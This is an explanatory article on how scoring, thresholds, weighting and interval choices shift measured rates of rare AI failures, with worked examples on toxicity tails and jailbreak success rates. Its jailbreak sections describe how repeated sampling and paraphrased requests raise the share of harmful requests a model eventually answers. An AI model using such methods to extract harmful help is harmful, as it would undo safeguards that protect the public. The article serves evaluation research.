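# How post-processing choices change measured rates of rare failures in AI evaluations

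## From raw outputs to a reported failure rate

An AI evaluation runs a system on a set of inputs and measures how it behaves. Safety evaluations often report a failure rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that would help someone commit a crime, or the number of crashes a driverless car has per million miles. A failure is any output or event that the evaluators set out to count. Well-built systems rarely fail, perhaps once in a thousand or a million cases. A tail rate is the frequency of a rare failure per output, query, user, mile or other stated unit.

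An AI system produces text or driving logs, and evaluators turn these into a failure rate by post-processing, which covers everything they do between the output and the published figure. They score the outputs, set a threshold, count the failures, correct the count for known errors, reweight it and extrapolate from it. Competent people can disagree at every step, and when failures are rare, the disagreement can change the result several-fold.

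### One evaluation, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Its evaluators write 500 questions, half on sensitive matters such as overdoses and half on everyday complaints, and collect 20 answers to each, for a total of 10,000 outputs.

Reading all the answers would take weeks, so the evaluators give them to a judge. A judge can be a person, a simple classifier or, as here, a second language model (the kind of system that runs the chatbot). It gives every answer a danger score between 0 and 1. The scores depend on which judge the evaluators choose and how they word its instructions.

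The evaluators then need to choose a threshold, the score above which an answer counts as a failure. Four answers count at a threshold of 0.9, ten at 0.75 and thirty at 0.5, so the reported failure rate is 0.04%, 0.1% or 0.3%, depending only on the threshold. Suppose they choose 0.75.

Ten failures in 10,000 outputs is a rate of 0.1%. But all ten came from four of the 500 questions, so 0.8% of questions drew at least one dangerous answer. Both figures are correct, and they differ eightfold because one is a share of outputs and the other a share of questions. The image-sharing site Pinterest faces the same choice of what to count when it measures how much content breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) count views instead of posts, since a post may reach many people or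 nobody.

Judges make mistakes, so the evaluators ask doctors to label a large set of answers independently. Suppose the doctors' labels show that the judge catches 60% of real failures (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 (its false positive rate). Then about one of the ten flags is false, and the other nine are 60% of the real failures. The corrected count is therefore 15, or 0.15%. The evaluators must decide whether to apply this correction and how much to trust the doctors' sample.

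The mix of questions also differs from real use, since half of the 500 are sensitive, compared with perhaps 5% of what people ask. Eight of the ten flags came from the sensitive half and two from the everyday half. Weighting each half by its share of real use gives 0.05 × 8/5,000 + 0.95 × 2/5,000, or 0.046%, which becomes about 0.06% after the correction for the judge's errors. Whether to weight depends on which population the rate should describe. Weighting also makes the rate depend heavily on the two everyday flags, which both came from the same question and supply more than four fifths of the weighted rate before correction.

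Finally, the company wants to know what will happen after release. At a million questions a day, a 0.06% failure rate means 600 dangerous answers a day. If failures are independent, a user who asks 100 questions has about a 6% chance of getting at least one. If failures cluster among people who ask about a few subjects, far fewer users will get one, but those who do will get several. These estimates all depend on future questions resembling the tested ones.

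The evaluators could now report 0.1% of answers, 0.8% of questions, 0.15%, 0.06% or 600 a day without a single false statement.

Real evaluations have the same structure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five language models and drew 10,000 answers per request. Their judge scored answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. They then estimated the same rates from fewer answers by importance sampling, and extrapolated to untested requests. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model in which failures are common, then weights each answer to recover the original model's rate.

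### Why rarity makes the choices matter

When failures are rare, the measured rate depends on how evaluators classify a handful of outputs. The chatbot failed on ten of its 10,000 answers, so twenty more failures from a lower threshold triple the rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If it had failed on 4,000 answers, the same twenty would have moved the rate only from 40% to 40.2%.

Harmless outputs cause a less obvious problem because they are so numerous that even a judge that rarely flags them by mistake can raise as many false alarms as there are real violations. Dobi and colleagues work through a case where 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10,000 items, that gives ten real violations and about ten false alarms, so roughly half of the flagged items are harmless. If 40% of the items were violations, the same judge would raise only six false alarms alongside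 4,000 real cases. Missed violations do less damage at low rates, because a judge that misses a tenth of them lowers the measured rate by only a tenth. The Pinterest team therefore tunes its labelling model mainly against false positives.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge's errors push low rates up and high rates down. If a judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, measured accuracy is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. Raw rates of rare failures are usually too high, though a judge with very few false alarms and poor recall can still undercount, as in the medical example, where ten flags corresponded to fifteen failures. The corrected estimate in that example also depends heavily on the judge's false positive rate. If that rate were five in 10,000 instead of one, false alarms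 alone would exceed the reweighted rate of 0.046%, and the corrected estimate would fall below zero. The doctors would have to label something like ten thousand harmless answers to tell those two false positive rates apart.

### How much ten failures can tell

Even if the judge is perfect and the post-processing choices are settled, a count of ten failures in 10,000 answers depends partly on chance. Another 10,000 answers from the same chatbot might contain six failures or fifteen. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the evaluation were repeated many times, the method used to calculate the interval should produce a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time.

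The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) is calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in $n$ independent trials. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are failures, the lower end of the interval is the rate at which ten or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 0.05%. The upper end is the rate at which ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 0.18%. The true rate could therefore be half the measured rate of 0.1% or nearly twice it.

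When evaluators find no failures, they can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate by hand. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean outputs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which for large $n$ is very nearly $3/n$, an approximation known as the rule of three. The upper bound for 3,000 clean outputs is about 0.1%, because a system that fails once per thousand outputs would still produce 3,000 clean ones about 5% of the time. Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The rule is one-sided, with all of the 5% risk of error on the upper end. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the upper limit of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows 2.5% at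 each end, as $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or about 0.12% for 3,000 clean outputs.

Most published error bars come from a different formula, the normal approximation, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate. It assumes that measured rates scatter symmetrically around the true rate in a bell curve. Counts of rare failures are skewed instead, because they cannot fall below zero but can land well above their average. For ten failures in 10,000 outputs, the formula gives 0.04% to 0.16%, and the upper limit, which matters most for safety, is too low. With three failures or fewer, the lower limit is negative, however many outputs there are. With no failures, the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which would mean that the system never fails. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data, gives the same result when there are no failures, because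 every resample contains only zeros.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that a nominal 95% normal interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time when that rate is one in 1,000 and the sample size is about 600. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the 55% of samples with no failures, for which the interval runs from zero to zero and so excludes the true rate. Coverage improves slowly as samples grow. In the simulations of *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023), where samples averaged ten failures, the normal interval contained the true rate 92.6% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 97.5%.

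The Clopper-Pearson interval thus errs on the wide side, which some statisticians dislike. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) prefer either the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves better near zero, or a simple Bayesian interval. For ten failures in 10,000 outputs, the Wilson interval also runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the choice matters little at this count. In their full title, they warn against using the normal approximation with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but their basic simulations spread the true rate evenly between 0 and 1, so few of the simulated rates are near zero. When failures are rare, the approximation needs a large number of failures, so 10,000 outputs with three failures is still a small sample.

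Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes many outputs. By McGrath and Burke's figures, measuring a rate of one in 1,000 to within 40% of its value takes about 24,000 outputs with the normal formula and 34,000 with Clopper-Pearson. Measuring it to within 10% takes about 380,000, and each figure is ten times larger for a rate of one in 10,000. With fewer outputs, the interval's limits move abruptly. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied Clopper-Pearson intervals to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They saw no harmful answers at the lower setting, so the lower limit stayed at zero throughout. At the higher setting they saw four, and the interval jumped each time one appeared.

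All of these formulas assume independent outputs, but the ten medical failures came from four questions, and answers to the same question tend to fail together. If we count questions instead of outputs, four failures in 500 give an interval from about 0.2% to 2%, a ninefold range instead of a fourfold one. How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about the fixed set of test questions or the wider universe of similar questions, a distinction that NIST, the US standards agency, makes in its 2026 publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Claims about the wider universe need wider intervals because the test questions are themselves a sample from it.

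### Errors that more data does not shrink

The previous calculations cover only sampling error, which comes from chance in which outputs were sampled. Collecting four times as many outputs roughly halves the width of the interval but does not reduce error due to method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the raw share of flagged outputs estimates how often the judge flags, which equals the true rate only in special cases, such as when the judge is perfect.

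If the true failure rate is again 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, the expected share of flagged outputs is 0.19%. For 10,000 outputs, that means about 19 flags and an interval of about 0.11% to 0.30%. With ten million outputs, the interval narrows to 0.187% to 0.193%, but the estimate is still almost twice the true rate. Similarly, collecting more outputs can't settle which weights to use or whether a threshold should be 0.5 or 0.75. The only way to see how such a choice affects the result is to recompute the result under the alternatives.

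The rule of three has the same limitation, because it bounds the rate of flags rather than the rate of failures. If the judge catches a fifth of failures, 3,000 outputs without a flag are compatible with a failure rate of 0.5%. Evaluators can know what share the judge catches only if people have checked its work. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges for agents that handle transactions, found a set of conversations on which the judge flagged nothing. It concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels.

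### The weather forecaster's meaning of post-processing

In meteorology, post-processing instead means correcting a weather model's systematic errors. If a model runs a degree too warm in a certain valley every winter, the weather service learns the error from past forecasts and subtracts it before publishing. The US National Weather Service has done this since 1968, according to *A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023). *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) reviews the methods, which range from subtracting a constant to using neural networks to reshape a whole probability distribution.

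This kind of post-processing changes the product people receive, so evaluating the corrected forecast measures a different system from evaluating the raw one. A chatbot company also changes its product when it adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers before users see them. An evaluator's post-processing changes only the reported number and leaves the system as it was. Anyone comparing two weather models needs to check whether either forecast was corrected before scoring, because the comparison can involve both kinds of post-processing.

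Weather services also need a way to grade probabilities, since one night's outcome can't show whether a forecast of "10% chance of frost" was right. They use scoring rules, which assign a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), is proper. If frost comes on 10% of such nights, the average penalty is 0.09 for a forecaster who says 10%, 0.10 for one who says 0% and 0.25 for one who says 50%. The absolute difference is improper, because on the same nights its average penalty is 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%. With rare events, it favors forecasters who say the probability is zero.

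## Toxicity scores: how the scale and the threshold create or remove a heavy tail

A failure rate measures how often outputs score above a threshold, but not how far above it they score. Two chatbots can each give a toxic answer once in a thousand times, even if one's toxic answers are mildly rude and the other's are vicious. Some researchers therefore want evaluations to describe the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly outputs become rarer as they get worse. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether tail shape provides any information about language models that simpler statistics don't.

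Zhou tested four small open-weight models released in 2024 (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo). Each model continued 30,000 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used collection of web text. Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, then scored each continuation from 0 to 1. Three findings about tail shape that had looked publishable did not hold when Zhou used more prompts, changed the scale of the scores or moved the threshold.

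### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes maxima and far tails, offers a standard method. The analyst chooses a high threshold $u$, keeps only the scores above it and records the excess $y$, the amount by which each score exceeds $u$. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the share of excesses larger than $y$ is

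$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$, the tail index, sets the shape. Statisticians call a tail heavy when $\xi$ is positive. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, which declines exponentially. With $\sigma = 1$, about one excess in 22,000 is larger than 10 if $\xi = 0$, one in 36 if $\xi = 0.5$, and one in 11 if $\xi = 1$, while no excess can be larger than 2 if $\xi = -0.5$.

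Zhou set the threshold at a percentile of each model's own scores, so the 95th percentile keeps the top 5%. This threshold only marks where the curve starts, and most scores above it belong to harmless text. In a pilot run, Qwen's average score was 0.0027, so at most about one in nine of its top 5% of scores could have been above 0.5.

### A difference that came from 100 scores

The pilot compared Qwen with and without random noise added to its inputs. Each version continued 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores above the 95th percentile. The estimated tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it. That difference of 0.28 would mean that noise makes extreme scores a good deal more common. Both versions also passed the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether data are consistent with the distribution fitted to them. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the indices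 were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The pilot's difference was well within estimation error. With $n$ excesses, the standard error of an estimated tail index is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. For 100 excesses and an index around 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26, so estimates for two identical models would differ by 0.28 or more roughly one time in four. The pilot's own 95% intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, overlap widely, so a reader could have dismissed the finding without a larger run.

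The same error formula gives the number of excesses needed per model:

$$n \ge \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}$$

$\Delta\xi$ is the smallest difference in $\xi$ worth detecting. The two $z$ values depend on the error rates the analyst will accept. A 5% chance of a false alarm gives 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives 0.84. If $\xi$ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 excesses per model, which requires about 31,400 prompts per model when the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many.

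Heavier tails need more data because the required number of excesses grows in proportion to $(1+\xi)^2$. At Qwen's index of 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.10 in the index takes about 5,700 excesses, or 113,000 prompts. Zhou's 30,000 prompts yield 1,500 excesses, which is almost enough for a light tail but far too few for a heavy one.

### Scores that cannot exceed 1

All four models seemed to have very heavy tails at the 95th percentile of Detoxify's original scores. After Zhou converted the scores to the logit scale and raised the threshold to the 99th percentile, all four tail indices were slightly below zero.

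| Model | Tail index, original scores, 95th percentile | Tail index, logit scores, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

The indices for the original scores can't be literally right. A positive index implies that scores have no upper limit, and an index of 1 or more implies that their average is infinite, but no Detoxify score can exceed 1. Three of the four models also failed the Anderson-Darling test. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile without changing the scale moved Mistral-Nemo's index from 1.21 to −1.01, from an extremely heavy tail to one with a hard limit. At that threshold, 14% of the remaining scores were above 0.9, close to the maximum of 1.

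The scores have a ceiling because Detoxify first computes a number that can take any value, then squeezes it into the range 0 to 1. The logit transform, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, undoes the squeezing. It turns a score of 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. On the original scale, 0.99 and 0.999 are only 0.009 apart, so a curve fitted to the scores treats them as almost equal. On the logit scale they are 2.3 apart, slightly more than the distance between 0.5 and 0.9.

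All four models passed the Anderson-Darling test on the logit scale with the threshold at the 99th percentile. The scale and the threshold change together in the table, but for Qwen, changing the scale alone seems to have been enough to remove the heavy tail. Zhou recomputed Qwen's tail index on the logit scale at thresholds from the 70th percentile to the 98.5th, and the only positive value was 0.008.

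A tail index depends on the scale as well as the model, so Zhou goes too far in calling the light tails the true ones and the heavy tails an artifact of the ceiling. For small scores the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, and taking logarithms turns any power-law tail into an exponential one. Suppose the share of outputs with a logit above $x$ declines as $e^{-x/\sigma}$, which is a light tail. The share with an original score above $s$ then declines as $s^{-1/\sigma}$, a heavy tail with index $\sigma$, until the scores get close to 1. An index of 0 on one scale and 0.9 on the other can therefore describe the same outputs. The logit scale is better for fitting the curve because the curve fits the data there, but a logit of 6.9 is no more a measure of harm than a score of 0.999. Zhou does not claim that the logit is the only suitable transform or the best one.

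### One threshold in five

On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th percentile to the 99th. Only one of these 30 comparisons was positive. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar average scores and similar averages over their worst tenth, but their tail indices differed by 0.139 and the 95% intervals did not overlap. An evaluator who tested only the 97th percentile would have found this positive result without seeing that the other four thresholds gave none.

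To guard against this, analysts estimate the index at many thresholds and plot the results, which is called a threshold-stability scan. If excesses over some threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution, excesses over any higher threshold follow one with the same $\xi$, so the plot should level off. The plots in Zhou's scans did not level off. The standard deviation of each model's index across thresholds was between 0.11 and 0.19, about as large as the difference at the 97th percentile.

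Zhou rejects the finding on the grounds that Qwen's index at the 97th percentile differs by more than 0.05 from its values at both the 95th and the 99th. The published figures support only part of this claim. Qwen's index was 0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th, a difference of only 0.012, so the rejection has to rest on the difference from the 95th. At the 99th percentile the two models still differed by 0.095, though their intervals overlapped. The finding is too unstable to publish, but the scan doesn't prove that the two tails have the same shape.

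### Five gates for a claim about tail shape

To prevent such false findings, Zhou proposes five checks, called gates, with limits fixed before the main run. Two models have to pass all of them before anyone may claim that their tails differ in shape.

1. The models have similar average scores. The 95% interval for the difference must lie entirely between −0.10 and +0.10 on the logit scale.
2. They have similar averages over their worst tenth, with the interval for the difference between −0.20 and +0.20.
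3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. Each model passes the Anderson-Darling test with a p-value above 0.05.
5. Moving the threshold by two percentile points in either direction changes each model's index by less than 0.05.

The two indices must then differ by more than 0.10, and their 95% intervals must not overlap.

The gates for averages exist because tail shape adds no useful information when simpler statistics already separate the models. They require positive evidence that the averages are similar, because an ordinary significance test on a small sample will fail to find a difference between almost any two models. A shift of 0.10 on the logit scale is small, equivalent to an average score rising from 0.003 to 0.0033.

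At the 99th percentile, five of the six pairs failed at least one of these two gates. The only comparable pair was Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, whose difference of 0.095 fell just short of the required 0.10. Doubling the permitted differences in gates 1 and 2 admits three pairs, but none of those passes either.

This negative result is weak evidence about the models. Zhou tested the final criteria on simulated data with known tail indices and found that they detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, because about half of all estimates fall below the required minimum by chance. With 1,500 excesses per model, they detect a difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time. When the tails are identical, they raise a false alarm at most 4% of the time. But 30,000 prompts leave only about 300 scores above the 99th percentile, fewer than the 500 that the third gate requires, so the main comparison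 should have stopped there under its own rules. Zhou reports failing to detect a difference in the one comparable pair and does not claim that no difference exists.

The original plan also specified the 95th percentile and the unconverted scores. Zhou reports switching to the logit scale and the 99th percentile after seeing the data. These changes made a positive finding less likely, but Zhou warns that a similar series of reasonable-looking changes could produce a false one elsewhere. The gates have let a genuine difference through only in simulation, so it is not known whether they would do so on real data.

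All of the toxicity evidence comes from one set of prompts and one classifier. Zhou also tried a second scorer, but it measured how improbable each continuation was under Qwen2.5-3B, not toxicity. With this scorer, every model failed the Anderson-Darling test at the thresholds tried, so the fit can fail even when scores have no ceiling. Zhou's examples from the far tail are stray computer code, boilerplate and formatting instructions.

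### The average over the worst tenth

Evaluators can describe a tail without fitting a curve to it by using conditional value-at-risk, a statistic from finance that averages a fixed share of the results, starting from the worst. Zhou uses the worst tenth and calls the statistic TVaR, for tail value-at-risk. In the pilot, Qwen's average score was 0.0027 overall and 0.0206 over the worst tenth. The worst tenth therefore contributed about three quarters of the overall average, so the two statistics will usually move together. An average of 0.0206 also means that most of the worst tenth was harmless. A tenth is much too broad for failures that occur once in a thousand outputs, but the worst thousandth of 30,000 outputs contains only 30.

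In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) argue for ranking models by their tails. They object to the mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic, because it measures how often a model beats its rivals but not how badly it loses. They instead use second-order stochastic dominance, in which model A dominates model B if, for every share $p$, the average over A's worst $p$ of results is at least as good as the average over B's. Anyone averse to risk would then prefer A. Real models seldom dominate each other at every $p$, so the method measures how far each pair falls short of dominance and uses that to rank the models.

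The choice made a large difference for one model. Nitsure and colleagues compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions using eight automatic measures of quality. Google's Flan-T5 came fifth or sixth by mean win rate, depending on how they combined the measures, and last by second-order dominance. They also used ChatGPT's grades as a stand-in for human judgment, and ranking the models by dominance on those grades put Flan-T5 eleventh or twelfth. A model with an average leaderboard rank can evidently still have severe failures.

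That result concerns following instructions. For toxicity, Nitsure and colleagues ranked five models without giving mean win rates, so the comparison doesn't show whether accounting for the tail changes a toxicity ranking. It does show that the ranking can depend on which text is scored. On toxic prompts, MPT-30B ranked first and Llama 2 70B fourth when the classifier scored only the continuation. When it scored the prompt and continuation together, the two models swapped places.

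Zhou prefers the dominance method for data like these because it needs no estimate of $\xi$. But an average over the worst cases still depends on the scale. Suppose one model's two worst answers both score 0.9, while another's score 0.5 and 0.999. The first model is worse on the original scale, where the averages are 0.90 and 0.75, but the second is worse on the logit scale, where they are 2.2 and 3.5, because the logit scale gives more weight to the single extreme answer.

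Using ranks avoids this problem, because a logit transform leaves them unchanged. When Nitsure and colleagues combine several measures, they first replace each score with its rank among the outputs of all the models. However, ranks don't show how much worse one answer is than the next.

### When the scorer changes

For most of the past decade, researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. *RealToxicityPrompts* drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal ranges of Perspective scores, split each sentence in two, and labelled about 22,000 of the resulting prompts toxic because they scored 0.5 or more.

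Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) submitted the same text again in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49%). The highest of the four ranges, which had held 25,000 full sentences, now held about 5,200.

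They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, altering 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A small change in score can move a model many places when many models have nearly the same score. Rescoring could also affect the conclusions of papers on reducing toxicity, because many copied older methods' scores from earlier publications. A new method scored with the current classifier could look better than an old one only because the classifier had become more lenient.

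In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found problems beyond retraining. Jigsaw had normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a real forum would be toxic. Researchers still turned scores into labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so the same threshold can also have different effects in different languages.

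According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective service will close on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed record for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable parameters and a recorded version.

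Detoxify is downloadable, so anyone who keeps the version Zhou used can reproduce the scores. But its developers, who trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, warn in their documentation that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Zhou prints three of Mistral-Nemo's highest-scoring continuations: a threat in a piece of fiction, a football fan's complaint about a losing season, and a quoted argument among passengers. All three contain swearing and score between 0.995 and 0.998. The logit transform spreads these scores between 5.3 and 6.1, but the quoted argument scores highest, and the threat scores only 0.1 above the football complaint.

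## Jailbreak tests: what is counted as a success, and per what

A jailbreak test measures whether a model helped with a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse, whereas a toxicity classifier rates a text without regard to what the user asked for. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the model's training to refuse, often by rewording the request. Researchers report how well jailbreaks work as an attack success rate. Despite its name, this rate is the share of requests in most papers, not the share of attacks. If researchers collect several answers to a request, they usually count the request as a success when any of the answers was harmful.

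The same answers can produce very different success rates depending on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, without any jailbreak. They collected 100 answers to each request and scored them with three judges. A keyword search, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%, and Qwen3-30B, a language model following written scoring instructions, gave 50%. One author read answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. With only one answer per request, all three judges gave 0%.

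### What the judge accepts

The keyword search gave a success rate of 100% because it only checks for refusals. Among 100 answers to the same request, at least one is likely to ramble or change the subject without refusing, and the search counts that answer as a success.

The choice of judge also changes which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. One attack ranked first with the keyword search, at 96%, and last with Qwen3-30B, at 2.7%. They read the 50 final answers that one model gave to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request. But no judge was consistently the strictest. Another attack had a success rate of 0% with the classifier and 37% with Qwen3-30B.

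Qwen3-30B's instructions came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024 because many supposed jailbreaks produced nothing useful. It pairs 313 harmful requests with a scoring method. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

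A refusal scores 0, and an answer with top marks for both qualities scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't count, while one rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and does. The judge is instructed to choose the higher mark when in doubt, which makes borderline answers more likely to count.

StrongREJECT also exists as a small model trained to do the scoring. Angell and colleagues used this version, which has five possible values, with a threshold of 0.75. The values correspond to grades from 1 to 5, where grade 5 means the fullest possible help and grades 2 to 4 mean partial help. A score of 0.75 is grade 4, so the threshold counts useful but incomplete answers as successes. A threshold of 1 would count only complete help, and a threshold of 0.5 would add the middling answers. "Above 0.5" and "0.75 and above" select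 the same answers on this five-value scale, but not on the scale of eighths, because 0.625 lies between them.

The threshold matters more when more answers have middling scores. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, the average score was within about five percentage points of the success rate for every attack and model. Most scores were therefore probably close to 0 or 1, in which case a different threshold would have changed little. However, they say they still need to verify the code behind the scores.

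*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The judge using StrongREJECT's written instructions agreed with the labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. The best judge, JADES, which splits a request into parts and scores each one, agreed 92.3% and 95.2% of the time. The human labels also needed a threshold, because annotators for one set could call an answer partly successful. Mu counted these answers as successes.

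A judge that usually agrees with human labels can still give a very inaccurate success rate when successes are rare. One of Mu's sets contains 330 answers, none of them plain refusals, and people labelled 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks. A judge using the instructions from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, matched these labels 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that this judge flagged about 85 answers, including 30 by mistake, and missed 18 successes. These mistakes largely canceled out, so the measured rate was 26%, close to the 22% from human labels. If only 1% of the answers had been harmful, the same error rates would have produced a measured rate of about 12%. Plain refusals are easier to judge, so a test that includes them should have a lower rate of false alarms.

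### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues gave five models the StrongREJECT requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. They first collected one greedy answer to each request, in which the model always picked the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

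| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If each answer has an independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. This is 63% for 100 attempts with a 1% chance each, and also for 10,000 attempts with a 0.01% chance each. A model can therefore refuse a request almost every time and still count as having failed on it.

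The large percentages in the last column are shares of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so they tell us little about how often the models gave harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one to about 232 requests. If it gave exactly one to each, only 232 of its 3.13 million answers were harmful, or 0.007%. The true share of answers could be anywhere from 0.007% to 74%, because a request counts the same whether one or all 10,000 of its answers were harmful.

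More attempts can also reverse a ranking. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on five requests with greedy answers. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama failed on 11% and Qwen on 17%. After 10,000 answers to all 313 requests, Llama was worse, at 74.0% against Qwen's 63.9%.

Such a reversal can happen when one model's failures are concentrated in a few requests and another's are spread thinly over many. Suppose chatbot A gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest, while chatbot B gives one 0.1% of the time on 70% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, the expected attack success rate is 1% for A and 0.07% for B, so A is worse when users ask only once. With 100 attempts, the rates are 10% and 6.7%. With 10,000, A's rate is still 10% but B's is 70%, so B is worse when users keep asking.

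The wording of each request is also a choice, since people ask for the same thing in different ways. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. On the 100-request subset, using the most harmful paraphrase of each request raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among 100 answers from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The higher figures describe the worst of 25 wordings, so they should be grouped with the many-attempt rates.

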